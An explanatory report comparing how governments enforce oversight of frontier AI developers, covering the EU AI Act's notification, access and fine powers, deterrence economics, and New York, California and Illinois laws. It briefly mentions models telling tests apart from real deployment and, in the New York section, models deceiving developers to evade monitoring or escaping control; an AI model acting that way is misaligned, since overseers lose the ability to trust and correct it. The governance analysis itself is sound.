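# Enforcing Oversight of Frontier AI Developers: Mandatory, Voluntary and Planned Regimes Compared

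## What makes an oversight regime enforceable

Oversight of frontier AI developers consists of the laws, agreements and informal pressures through which governments try to learn what the most capable AI models can do and to influence how companies build and release them. A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. These models can each write text, produce code or operate a computer, whereas older systems did a single job. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of such companies small. Definitions of the frontier vary. Many laws use a compute threshold, which covers models trained with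 more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed number.

Governments want to see models before release because some abilities are dangerous as soon as the public has them. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, traces the White House's sudden interest in pre-release review to that model. But early testing is not enough, because test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment. So officials also want companies to report what goes wrong after release, but companies have commercial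 and competitive reasons to keep quiet.

Some of the risk arises before a model is released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies use their most capable systems in-house, often with fewer safeguards, to write code and speed up research. Internal use doesn't leave the traces that a released product does, such as user reports and press coverage. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit their trial protocols before testing begins, but most duties in AI law are tied to release. Kwon and Casper add that officials need information to oversee companies, but need oversight powers to get that information.

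### Three kinds of regime

Governments have taken three approaches to overseeing frontier AI developers. A mandatory regime is a law in force that imposes duties on developers and penalties for breaching them. Under a voluntary access arrangement, a developer lets a government body test a model, often before release, without being legally required to. A planned statutory regime is a bill, a draft or an announced intention to legislate, and is not yet binding.

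These labels describe legal form, which is a poor guide to what a government can do. Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute in force, but it relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, and carries no penalties for private companies. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) compares eight jurisdictions, including Japan, and cautions that statutes, strategies and voluntary guidance are different things. Some laws impose a duty whose details officials still have to settle in regulations, while voluntary guidance may spell out a practice more fully than any law, yet companies can ignore it without penalty. Binding provisions are also scarce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, among which it counts the European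 Union, and found only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in binding law.

A voluntary scheme may be backed by a threat. In June 2026 the United States set up voluntary pre-release testing and, as CSIS notes, used export controls that same month to block non-citizens' access to two Anthropic models. A developer that sees this may start to seek permission that no law requires, which is usually called de facto licensing. Even a bill can change companies' behavior if they expect that behaving badly in the meantime would lead to a harsher version.

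### Six tests

Enforceability is the extent to which a government can, legally and in practice, make a developer follow a rule or keep a promise. It depends on a clear duty, coverage of the right developers, a way to detect breaches, a meaningful sanction, legal authority that survives a court challenge, and staff able and willing to act.

A duty is clear when the developer, the regulator and a judge would agree on whether the developer had complied. A duty to report within 72 hours meets this test, unlike a duty to "manage risks responsibly". Many duties fall in between. California and New York both address models that companies use internally, but Kwon and Casper note that the laws depend on words like "extensively", which neither defines. A common approach is to require the developer to publish a safety framework and then hold the developer to it. The framework sets out which severe risks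 the developer tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. This gives regulators something definite to check, but it also lets the company write its own standard.

The duty must also fall on the companies that build frontier models. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, duties mostly fall on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms already supervised for other reasons. Outside the EU, none has a binding rule that developers must evaluate their models. A compute threshold can also miss a developer, for instance when its model matches the abilities of those above the threshold with less training.

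Enforcement also depends on detecting breaches, usually through incident reports, whistleblowers, outside audits and inspection. Existing regimes look weak here. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Under voluntary commitments, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), officials learn only what the laboratories choose to disclose. Formal powers do not always help. One bill in the US Congress would let regulators demand code, data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but Kwon and Casper observe that regulators would first have to know which company to ask.

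A sanction is effective when it harms the developer more than the breach benefited it. Fines are the obvious example, but bad publicity, lost contracts and market-removal power (the legal authority to restrict, withdraw or recall a model) may all do more harm.

The legal authority behind any sanction has to hold up in court. A developer with billions of dollars at stake can afford to litigate, and in the United States the federal government may also challenge state rules. An executive order of December 2025 set up a federal task force to contest state AI laws, according to CSIS. Officials who stretch an old power to cover a new problem probably run more legal risk than those who use a power written for that problem, but they can act much sooner.

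Enforcement also depends on whether an agency's staff are willing to act. Stigler (1974) observed in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that laws are enforced by an agency, which needs incentives as well as a mandate. Almost every evaluation body in Schwab and colleagues' sample lacks the power to act on what it finds. Willingness to act is harder to observe than headcount or legal powers. A government that wants its AI companies to get ahead of foreign rivals may not reward a regulator for slowing one down.

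### When a fine deters

A large fine is idle if nobody can detect the breach, and good detection is idle if the fine is trivial. The economics of crime makes this exact. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offense when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a company weighing a breach, let G be the gain, F the fine, and p the probability that the authority both detects the breach and punishes it. The company keeps G in either case. With probability p it also pays F, so on average the breach is worth G − pF, while complying is worth zero by comparison. The fine therefore deters when

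p × F > G,

or, put the other way, when p is larger than G/F. Stigler gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which makes an expected punishment of $100. Becker worked with utility rather than money, so that attitudes to risk count: a company that dislikes gambling will comply at a somewhat lower p.

A hypothetical developer earns $30 billion a year and would gain $100 million by skipping a month of safety testing. A fine of $900 million, or 3 percent of its annual revenue, would deter it if it thought the chance of punishment was more than about 11 percent (100/900). A $1 million fine would not deter it however good detection was, because even certain punishment would leave it $99 million ahead.

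Eleven percent is harder to reach than it sounds, because p is the chance that inspectors find a breach multiplied by the chance that the authority then fines the developer. If inspectors find three breaches in ten, and the authority issues a fine in one of every three cases they find, p is 10 percent and skipping the tests still pays. The fine may also fall well short of the maximum. Regulators have difficulty justifying stringent penalties for isolated failures because no system of governance prevents every failure, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). If the invented developer expects to pay a third of the $900 million, the break-even probability rises to 33 percent.

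Losses other than the fine make compliance more attractive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same condition to an Indian data-protection law and adds a reputational loss, L, so that a company complies when the cost of doing so is below p × (F + L). Its illustrative figures are 100 million rupees a year for compliance, a 2.5 billion rupee fine and 1 billion rupees in lost reputation. At those values, a 3 percent joint probability of breach and detection is enough, and the outcome depends on whether the regulator has the resources to detect breaches. For the invented developer, suppose that a public finding of breach would drive away business worth $400 million. Added to the $1 million fine, which is too small to deter the developer on its own, this would bring the total loss to $401 million, and the developer would comply once that outcome was about 25 percent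 likely. Removal from the market would also be a strong deterrent, since the developer's revenue of $30 billion a year is about $82 million a day.

Taken literally, the formula favors enormous fines and very few inspectors, because raising a fine costs nothing while detection requires staff and courts. Becker recognized this but noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is very severe. He cited studies of seven American felonies in which the likelihood of conviction usually affected the number of offenses more than the severity of punishment did, although crimes such as burglary and car theft are only a loose guide to how AI companies behave. Stigler objected to uniformly severe penalties because a thief who would lose his hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Similarly, if a developer faces the same ruinous fine for a late report as for hiding a dangerous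 test result, it has little reason not to hide the result once its report is late.

### The ladder from dialogue to closure

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a graduated set of responses called responsive regulation. They drew it as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. One version starts with persuasion and moves up through a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution and a temporary suspension of the license to operate, with permanent closure at the top. The regulator begins by cooperating, moves up a step when the company refuses to comply, and relents when the company reforms. The tough measures work mainly as threats. Braithwaite explains in *Responsive regulation* that signaling the capacity to escalate motivates companies to solve problems cooperatively at the base.

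The middle steps matter because a regulator whose only power is drastic can seldom use it. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is politically impossible except for the most extraordinary offenses, and broadcasters know this. An AI regulator that could only pull a model from the market would have the same difficulty punishing a late incident report, especially if millions of people relied on the model.

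In practice, gradual escalation has proved hard to carry out. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that officials liked the pyramid partly because it endorsed the professional autonomy they already wanted, which is a reason to be cautious about treating its popularity as proof that it works. The approach suits frontier AI in one respect, because a handful of developers return to the same officials with model after model, and a developer that cheats on one loses goodwill when it brings the next. The problem is speed. If each step takes weeks of letters and replies, the hypothetical developer will have skipped its month of testing and released the model before the regulator finishes drafting a warning.

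### What cooperation yields

Persuasion is cheaper than punishment, and Ayres and Braithwaite thought it also produced better information. In Braithwaite's fieldwork on coal mines and nursing homes, inspectors who acted as tough enforcers learned little, while those who were friendly and tried to persuade got tip-offs. Some managers took an inspector aside, complained that head office would not pay for a safety repair, and showed the inspector the files that proved it. Heavy punishment tends to make an industry look for loopholes, which the state then closes with increasingly specific rules.

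The argument may apply more strongly to AI, because much of what officials need is know-how that no statute could list in advance. A legal order can obtain a test report, but it is less effective at getting engineers to explain which tests they distrust or to help outsiders bring out abilities that a model does not readily show. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers. A developer can expose these without being legally required to, and the research consensus on using them for monitoring came largely from voluntary work across laboratories.

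Still, a developer that volunteers information also chooses what to leave out. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes review, in which government and industry exchange information, from accountability, which usually requires standards, independent evaluation and some way of checking conduct against commitments. John Braithwaite's cooperative regulators could also use coercion. Taxpayers generally comply with persuasion and education, Valerie Braithwaite wrote in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007), but they know the authority can do more. People in the nursing homes informed on others partly because they thought it was right and partly because they feared punishment. An agency that never punished would have given them only the first reason. The invented developer might readily lend such an agency a model to test, but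 it is much less certain to give up $100 million for another month of testing because the agency asked.

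## The European Union: compulsory notification backed by fines

The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on frontier AI developers. A single authority, the European Commission (the EU's executive arm), enforces them in every member state through its AI Office. Providers, the Act's term for companies that offer general-purpose AI models, have had duties under it since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) counts the Commission's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk uses of AI but, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, did not change these powers.

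### Notification without permission

The Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable models. A model is presumed to belong to this category once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model that used fewer. According to EY (2025), the criteria for designation include performance, usage and risk profile.

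*Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, requires the developer to act first by notifying the Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the threshold or the day it becomes known that the model will. A company planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations knows that its model will meet the threshold as soon as it approves the plan, so the Commission should hear of the model while it is still in training. The Commission appears to read the duty the same way, since its FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* tells providers to notify when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

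Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission but not to obtain a license or wait before release, so a developer that has met its other duties can release a model the day after notifying. It can also use the notification to argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. If the Commission rejects the argument as insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. A company whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

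If a developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model once it learns of it, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models in the category, so that customers and rivals can notice if one is missing. But the developer holds the records of how much computing power it used, and under Article 52 the Commission relies on the developer to report the figure.

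### Broad duties and a voluntary code

Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and summarize the model's training data. According to Wilson Sonsini, Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reports that Commission guidance names four systemic risks: help with biological attacks, loss of control over a model, offensive cyber operations and large-scale manipulation.

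Models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This delay leaves a limited gap in coverage, since developers replace their leading models well within two years.

Some of these duties are easy to check, such as having a training-data summary. The duty to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" is much harder to check, because a developer and a regulator could disagree in good faith about how many tests are enough. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains the duties in more detail. The Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes it as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53. Its safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with models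 in the systemic-risk category. That chapter directs them to write a safety framework like those many developers already publish.

The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as TechRepublic reported in *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. TechInformed noted that the first list included no Chinese companies, and the current one still lacks large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot.

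Companies that refused to sign the Code are still bound by the Act, so Meta has the same duties as OpenAI (Euronews, 2025). Signing changes how a company proves that it complies, and perhaps what happens if it fails. A signatory can point to the Code, while a non-signatory has to find its own way to show compliance and persuade the AI Office to accept it. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells non-signatories to expect more information requests, according to Christoph. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. When the first companies signed, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

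The Code is therefore voluntary in a narrower sense than the pledges AI companies make elsewhere. It offers an easier way to meet a duty that companies have whether or not they sign. Signing probably also carries some risk, because the AI Office can more easily establish that a company skipped a particular test if the company had promised to run it.

### From questions to recall

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission ask model providers for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must include its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request. Before the Commission sends one, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider.

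It is less certain whether a company would be fined for ignoring the first request. Article 91 says that the provider "shall supply" the information, and failure to comply is a ground for a fine, but in practice the Commission seems to allow a second chance. Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, reported that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a new one, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that as well. The first requests, in August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". Under a draft of the Digital Omnibus, companies would have had no obligation to answer a "simple request" but could have been fined for supplying distorted data, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. If the Commission treats its requests to model providers the same way,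 a developer could be fined immediately for a false answer, but not for initially failing to answer.

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, lets the AI Office test a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. The Office can do this only if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient to assess compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks at EU level, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. In the second case, it does not have to request information first. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing and may request access to the model, including its source code.

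The Act left the extent of access to later rules, which the Commission set in July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request the model's weights, entry to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. These powers matter because evaluators who can only send prompts to the public version of a model are likely to miss abilities that its safeguards hide, and a developer that can watch the test can work out what officials are worried about.

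To keep the outside experts independent, the same regulation requires the Commission to look at any ownership, management or staff they share with a developer, and at any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible but will narrow the choice of experts, and Christoph already describes the pool of evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as thin.

Under *Article 93*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, the Commission can then demand three kinds of measure. It may require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 obliges foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU), to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provision on compliance does not include Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after carrying out an evaluation that raised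 "serious and substantiated concern". Officials can therefore order a company to correct its paperwork more quickly than they can order it to make a dangerous model safer. They could instead go directly to restricting sales, for which the only stated condition is that the measure be necessary and appropriate.

In September 2026, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

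The July regulation also gives the Commission a faster option. When it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and makes a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings. This would suit a case in which a developer skipped safety tests for a month. It may also be the power most open to legal challenge. The Commission created it in an implementing regulation, under provisions that authorize it to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. A developer could argue in court that an emergency ban is neither of these. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. No court has yet ruled on the question.

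A developer can often avoid an order by offering to fix the problem. If, during a structured dialogue, it proposes commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies settle investigations by changing their behavior without a formal finding against them. The developer avoids a public finding, and the Commission gets a specific promise that is far easier to enforce than the duty to "assess and mitigate". If the developer breaks the promise, the Commission can reopen the case.

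### One ceiling for every offense

Commentators disagree about what a developer risks by refusing to cooperate. Christoph puts the maximum fine for ignoring an information request or denying access at 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, well below the 3 percent for other breaches. The Act has no such discount. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, sets one ceiling, which is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling applies to a provider that, intentionally or negligently,

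- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act,
- fails to comply with an information request, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly,
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, or
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, where it exceeds 3 percent of turnover. Christoph calculates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. Other EU laws allow higher percentages, up to 4 percent under the General Data Protection Regulation and 6 percent under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

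The difference between 1 and 3 percent would change the behavior of the hypothetical developer with revenue of $30 billion, which stood to gain $100 million by skipping a month of safety tests. Suppose that it skipped them and the Commission asks for the test records. If fines for refusing were capped at 1 percent, refusing would cost the developer at most $300 million, while handing over proof of the breach would expose it to a fine of up to $900 million. A company interested only in money would refuse. Under the actual text the maximum is $900 million either way, which removes the financial advantage of refusing but does not make cooperation cheaper. The Commission would have to do that itself, by fining concealment more heavily than the breach it concealed. It can do so because Article 101 requires it to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

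Losing access to the EU market could hurt the developer sooner than a fine. If a quarter of its revenue came from the EU, an interim ban on all its models would cost it about $20 million a day. Five days would cancel the gain from skipping the tests, and about six weeks would cost as much as the maximum fine. A ban on a single new model would cost less, because customers could keep using the old ones.

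Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow it at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The company may see the Commission's file, but the unredacted documents go only to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not pass them on to their client. A company that is fined can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

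The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. Every information request, request for access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of a proceeding restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time in court does not count. A developer therefore can't expect to escape a fine by waiting for the period to expire, but delay still helps it. If the invented developer discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a $900 million fine paid after five years is equivalent to about $559 million paid now, and the chance of punishment needed to deter the developer rises from 11 percent to about 18 percent.

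The Commission adopted these rules for model providers on 20 July 2026. A similar draft from October 2026 covers AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots. The Digital Omnibus gave the Commission exclusive supervision of AI systems that run on a model from the same company, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The draft would apply the same five-year and ten-year limits to those cases, and comparable rules on access to the file. Consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supported the draft but asked for more protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

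The powers over AI systems are in some ways stronger than those over models. They include inspections and periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company fails to comply. For models, Article 101 grants only fines, although it mentions periodic payments among the factors for setting an amount. A developer that delays giving access to a model therefore faces a single fine at the end, with no payments accumulating in the meantime. However, most frontier developers also sell a chatbot based on their own model, so the AI Office may be able to inspect that product even where its powers over models give it no right to inspect the developer's premises.

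### From dialogues to the first formal requests

For the first year, the AI Office was responsible for supervision but could not compel anyone to comply. It held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers gave it information and discussed how they assessed and mitigated systemic risks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, recalls a very cooperative approach.

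On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the Office sent its first formal requests. It asked some developers of the "most advanced" models about safety and security, and required more than 30 AI companies to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, described both sets of requests to Euractiv but did not name the recipients.

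On safety, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, including through physical security at the sites that hold it. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These are reasonable first questions, because a stolen model cannot be taken back and the Office could use the answers about evaluators to judge how far to rely on outside tests. But they concern procedure, and a company can answer them at length without revealing how a particular model performed.

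The copyright requests had a more specific trigger, which was a company's failure to publish the required form on training data or to reply to informal questions about copyright. More companies received copyright requests than other requests in this first round, probably because officials can easily spot a missing form, while nobody outside a company can see that it has tested for bioweapons risk too briefly.

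The Office also set up a tool for whistleblowers and another for general complaints, according to Mätzler, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. A separate channel lets companies that build products on someone else's model allege breaches of Articles 53 to 55, according to *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2026). These companies will notice missing documentation quickly because they need it to build their products, but a whistleblower inside the developer is more likely to report skipped tests.

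Since then the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. By early December 2026, four months into enforcement, it had publicly used only the first of its powers. There was no public sign that it had evaluated a model under Article 92, opened a formal proceeding or fined a model provider.

### Whether the threat is credible

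The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not appear to match the scale and complexity of its tasks. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That figure covers the whole supervisory capacity and the 36 staff are only one unit, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the Office is far smaller than Pour Demain thinks it needs to be. The Omnibus has meanwhile added AI systems to the Office's workload.

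The Act promises the Office adequate resources for enforcement, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This condition leaves the amount to the EU's annual budget negotiations.

Thirty-six people can send letters to 30 companies, but evaluating a frontier model is harder, particularly if the developer contests the scope of the access or the results. Before August, the Commission could not compel access, and the Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting any access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission promised a blueprint for structured access. Now that it can compel access, an early demand for a model that a developer would rather not share would be a better test of the regime than another round of questions.

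Verification is another weakness. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, such as how much computing power a company used and how its models scored in evaluations. They also urge the Commission to follow up its information requests by using its other powers, up to market removal and fines.

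Their objection about self-declaration concerns the probability of detection. If the hypothetical developer's own report is the main evidence that it ran the tests, it may reasonably put its chance of punishment below the 11 percent needed to deter it. The penalty for a misleading answer helps only if someone can tell that the answer is misleading. Whistleblowers and outside evaluators can detect some misleading answers, and a few random checks of test logs against declared results would probably help more than a higher maximum fine.

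The Digital Services Act is the nearest precedent, because the Commission also enforces it directly against the largest companies. Its duties for very large platforms took effect in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X over content moderation, transparency reporting and deceptive design, and it later opened others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that the proceedings still had an effect, because platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality took it more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

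On that timetable, it means very little that no AI developer has been fined after four months. The lack of a formal proceeding means somewhat more, but it is too early to call it reluctance. The AI Office is also less well placed than the platform team, which had more staff and could draw on years of experience in EU competition law. The AI Office has to develop its methods of investigating companies and testing models at the same time. It does have the advantage of being a single enforcer, whereas enforcement of the EU's data-protection law is split among national regulators in 27 countries, some of them short of resources.

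Faced with demands for tougher action, the Commission says it prefers to talk first. Its FAQ on the new powers calls the compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says they will continue and, if anything, intensify. The Commission keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. This approach is close to the bottom of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, and there is some evidence that the Office moves up when persuasion fails. Companies that ignored its informal questions about copyright received formal ones, and the October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed a judgment that their voluntary documents were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews reporting.

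Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received no request from the Office in August because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them in the preceding months. Those companies may have given full and convincing answers. But she did not name them, and the Commission's FAQ sets no standard for when dialogue is sufficient, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company satisfied the Office or merely had good relations with it.

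## New York, California and Illinois: state registration and disclosure laws

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws that share several features with the EU's AI Act, including published safety frameworks and mandatory incident reports. Their fines are far smaller than the EU's, and neither New York nor California lets an official keep a model off the market because it is unsafe. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, came first and has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 only California's law is in force.

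The three laws follow the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York and California both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and exclude models trained with less, however capable. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", defined as those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The laws target catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

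### Filing before operating in New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She had complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They copied much of California's law but added a registration duty that California does not have.

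The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, bars a large frontier developer from building, releasing or running a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The regulator is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The duty applies even to a company that trains its models elsewhere, if it offers them to New Yorkers.

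The statement describes the company, unlike the EU's notification, which describes a particular model. It lists every name the developer does business under, its main address and New York offices, and three people whom officials can contact. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, along with anyone who gave up such a stake in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only holders of 50 percent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands. The statute does not require information about computing power, test results or what a model can do, but the office designs the form and can require more.

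Large developers fund the office through "pro rata shares" that cover all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it therefore does not depend on annual budget negotiations. The statute leaves open how to divide the costs among developers. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would pay $2 million, twice the maximum fine for a first violation.

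Large developers will also have to send the office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another schedule that the office accepts. All frontier developers, large or small, will have to report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law. From 2028 the office will publish anonymized totals once a year.

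The 72-hour deadline is clear, but it applies to a narrow category of events. An incident counts if it causes catastrophic harm, or if someone dies or is injured because a model escaped control or because someone stole or tampered with its weights. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behavior. If a model broke into another company's servers but injured nobody, the incident would usually fall outside the definition.

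### Who enforces what

Two bodies share enforcement. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file a statement or to correct false information in one, and can collect any unpaid share of the costs. Larger penalties require the state's Attorney General to sue. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. (Davis Wright Tremaine describes fines "starting at" $1 million, but the statute makes that the ceiling.) The Attorney General can seek these penalties when a large developer

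- fails to publish or send a document that the law requires, or publishes one that does not comply,
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its own compliance,
- fails to report an incident, or
- fails to follow its own safety framework.

Private citizens cannot sue under the law. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller developer must report incidents but faces no stated fine for failing to do so.

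Splitting responsibility may cause trouble, because the office will receive the incident reports and quarterly summaries while the Attorney General holds the power to punish. The law requires the office only to "consider" passing reports on. It gives neither body a specific power to test a model or inspect a developer's premises, as the European Commission can do with models and some products built on them. The office's strongest tool may be its authority to write rules, which the corresponding agency in California lacks. The office can add reporting and publication requirements without new legislation, such as ones covering what a company learned after an incident.

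### The ban and the fines

The hypothetical developer with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in $1,000, the penalty for one day, in just over a second. A year without a disclosure statement would cost it $365,000. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reads the Attorney General's powers as also covering an unfiled statement, which would add as much as $1 million. Neither sum would matter to a company of this size, but it would save nothing by staying unregistered, because the office could still collect the developer's share of the costs.

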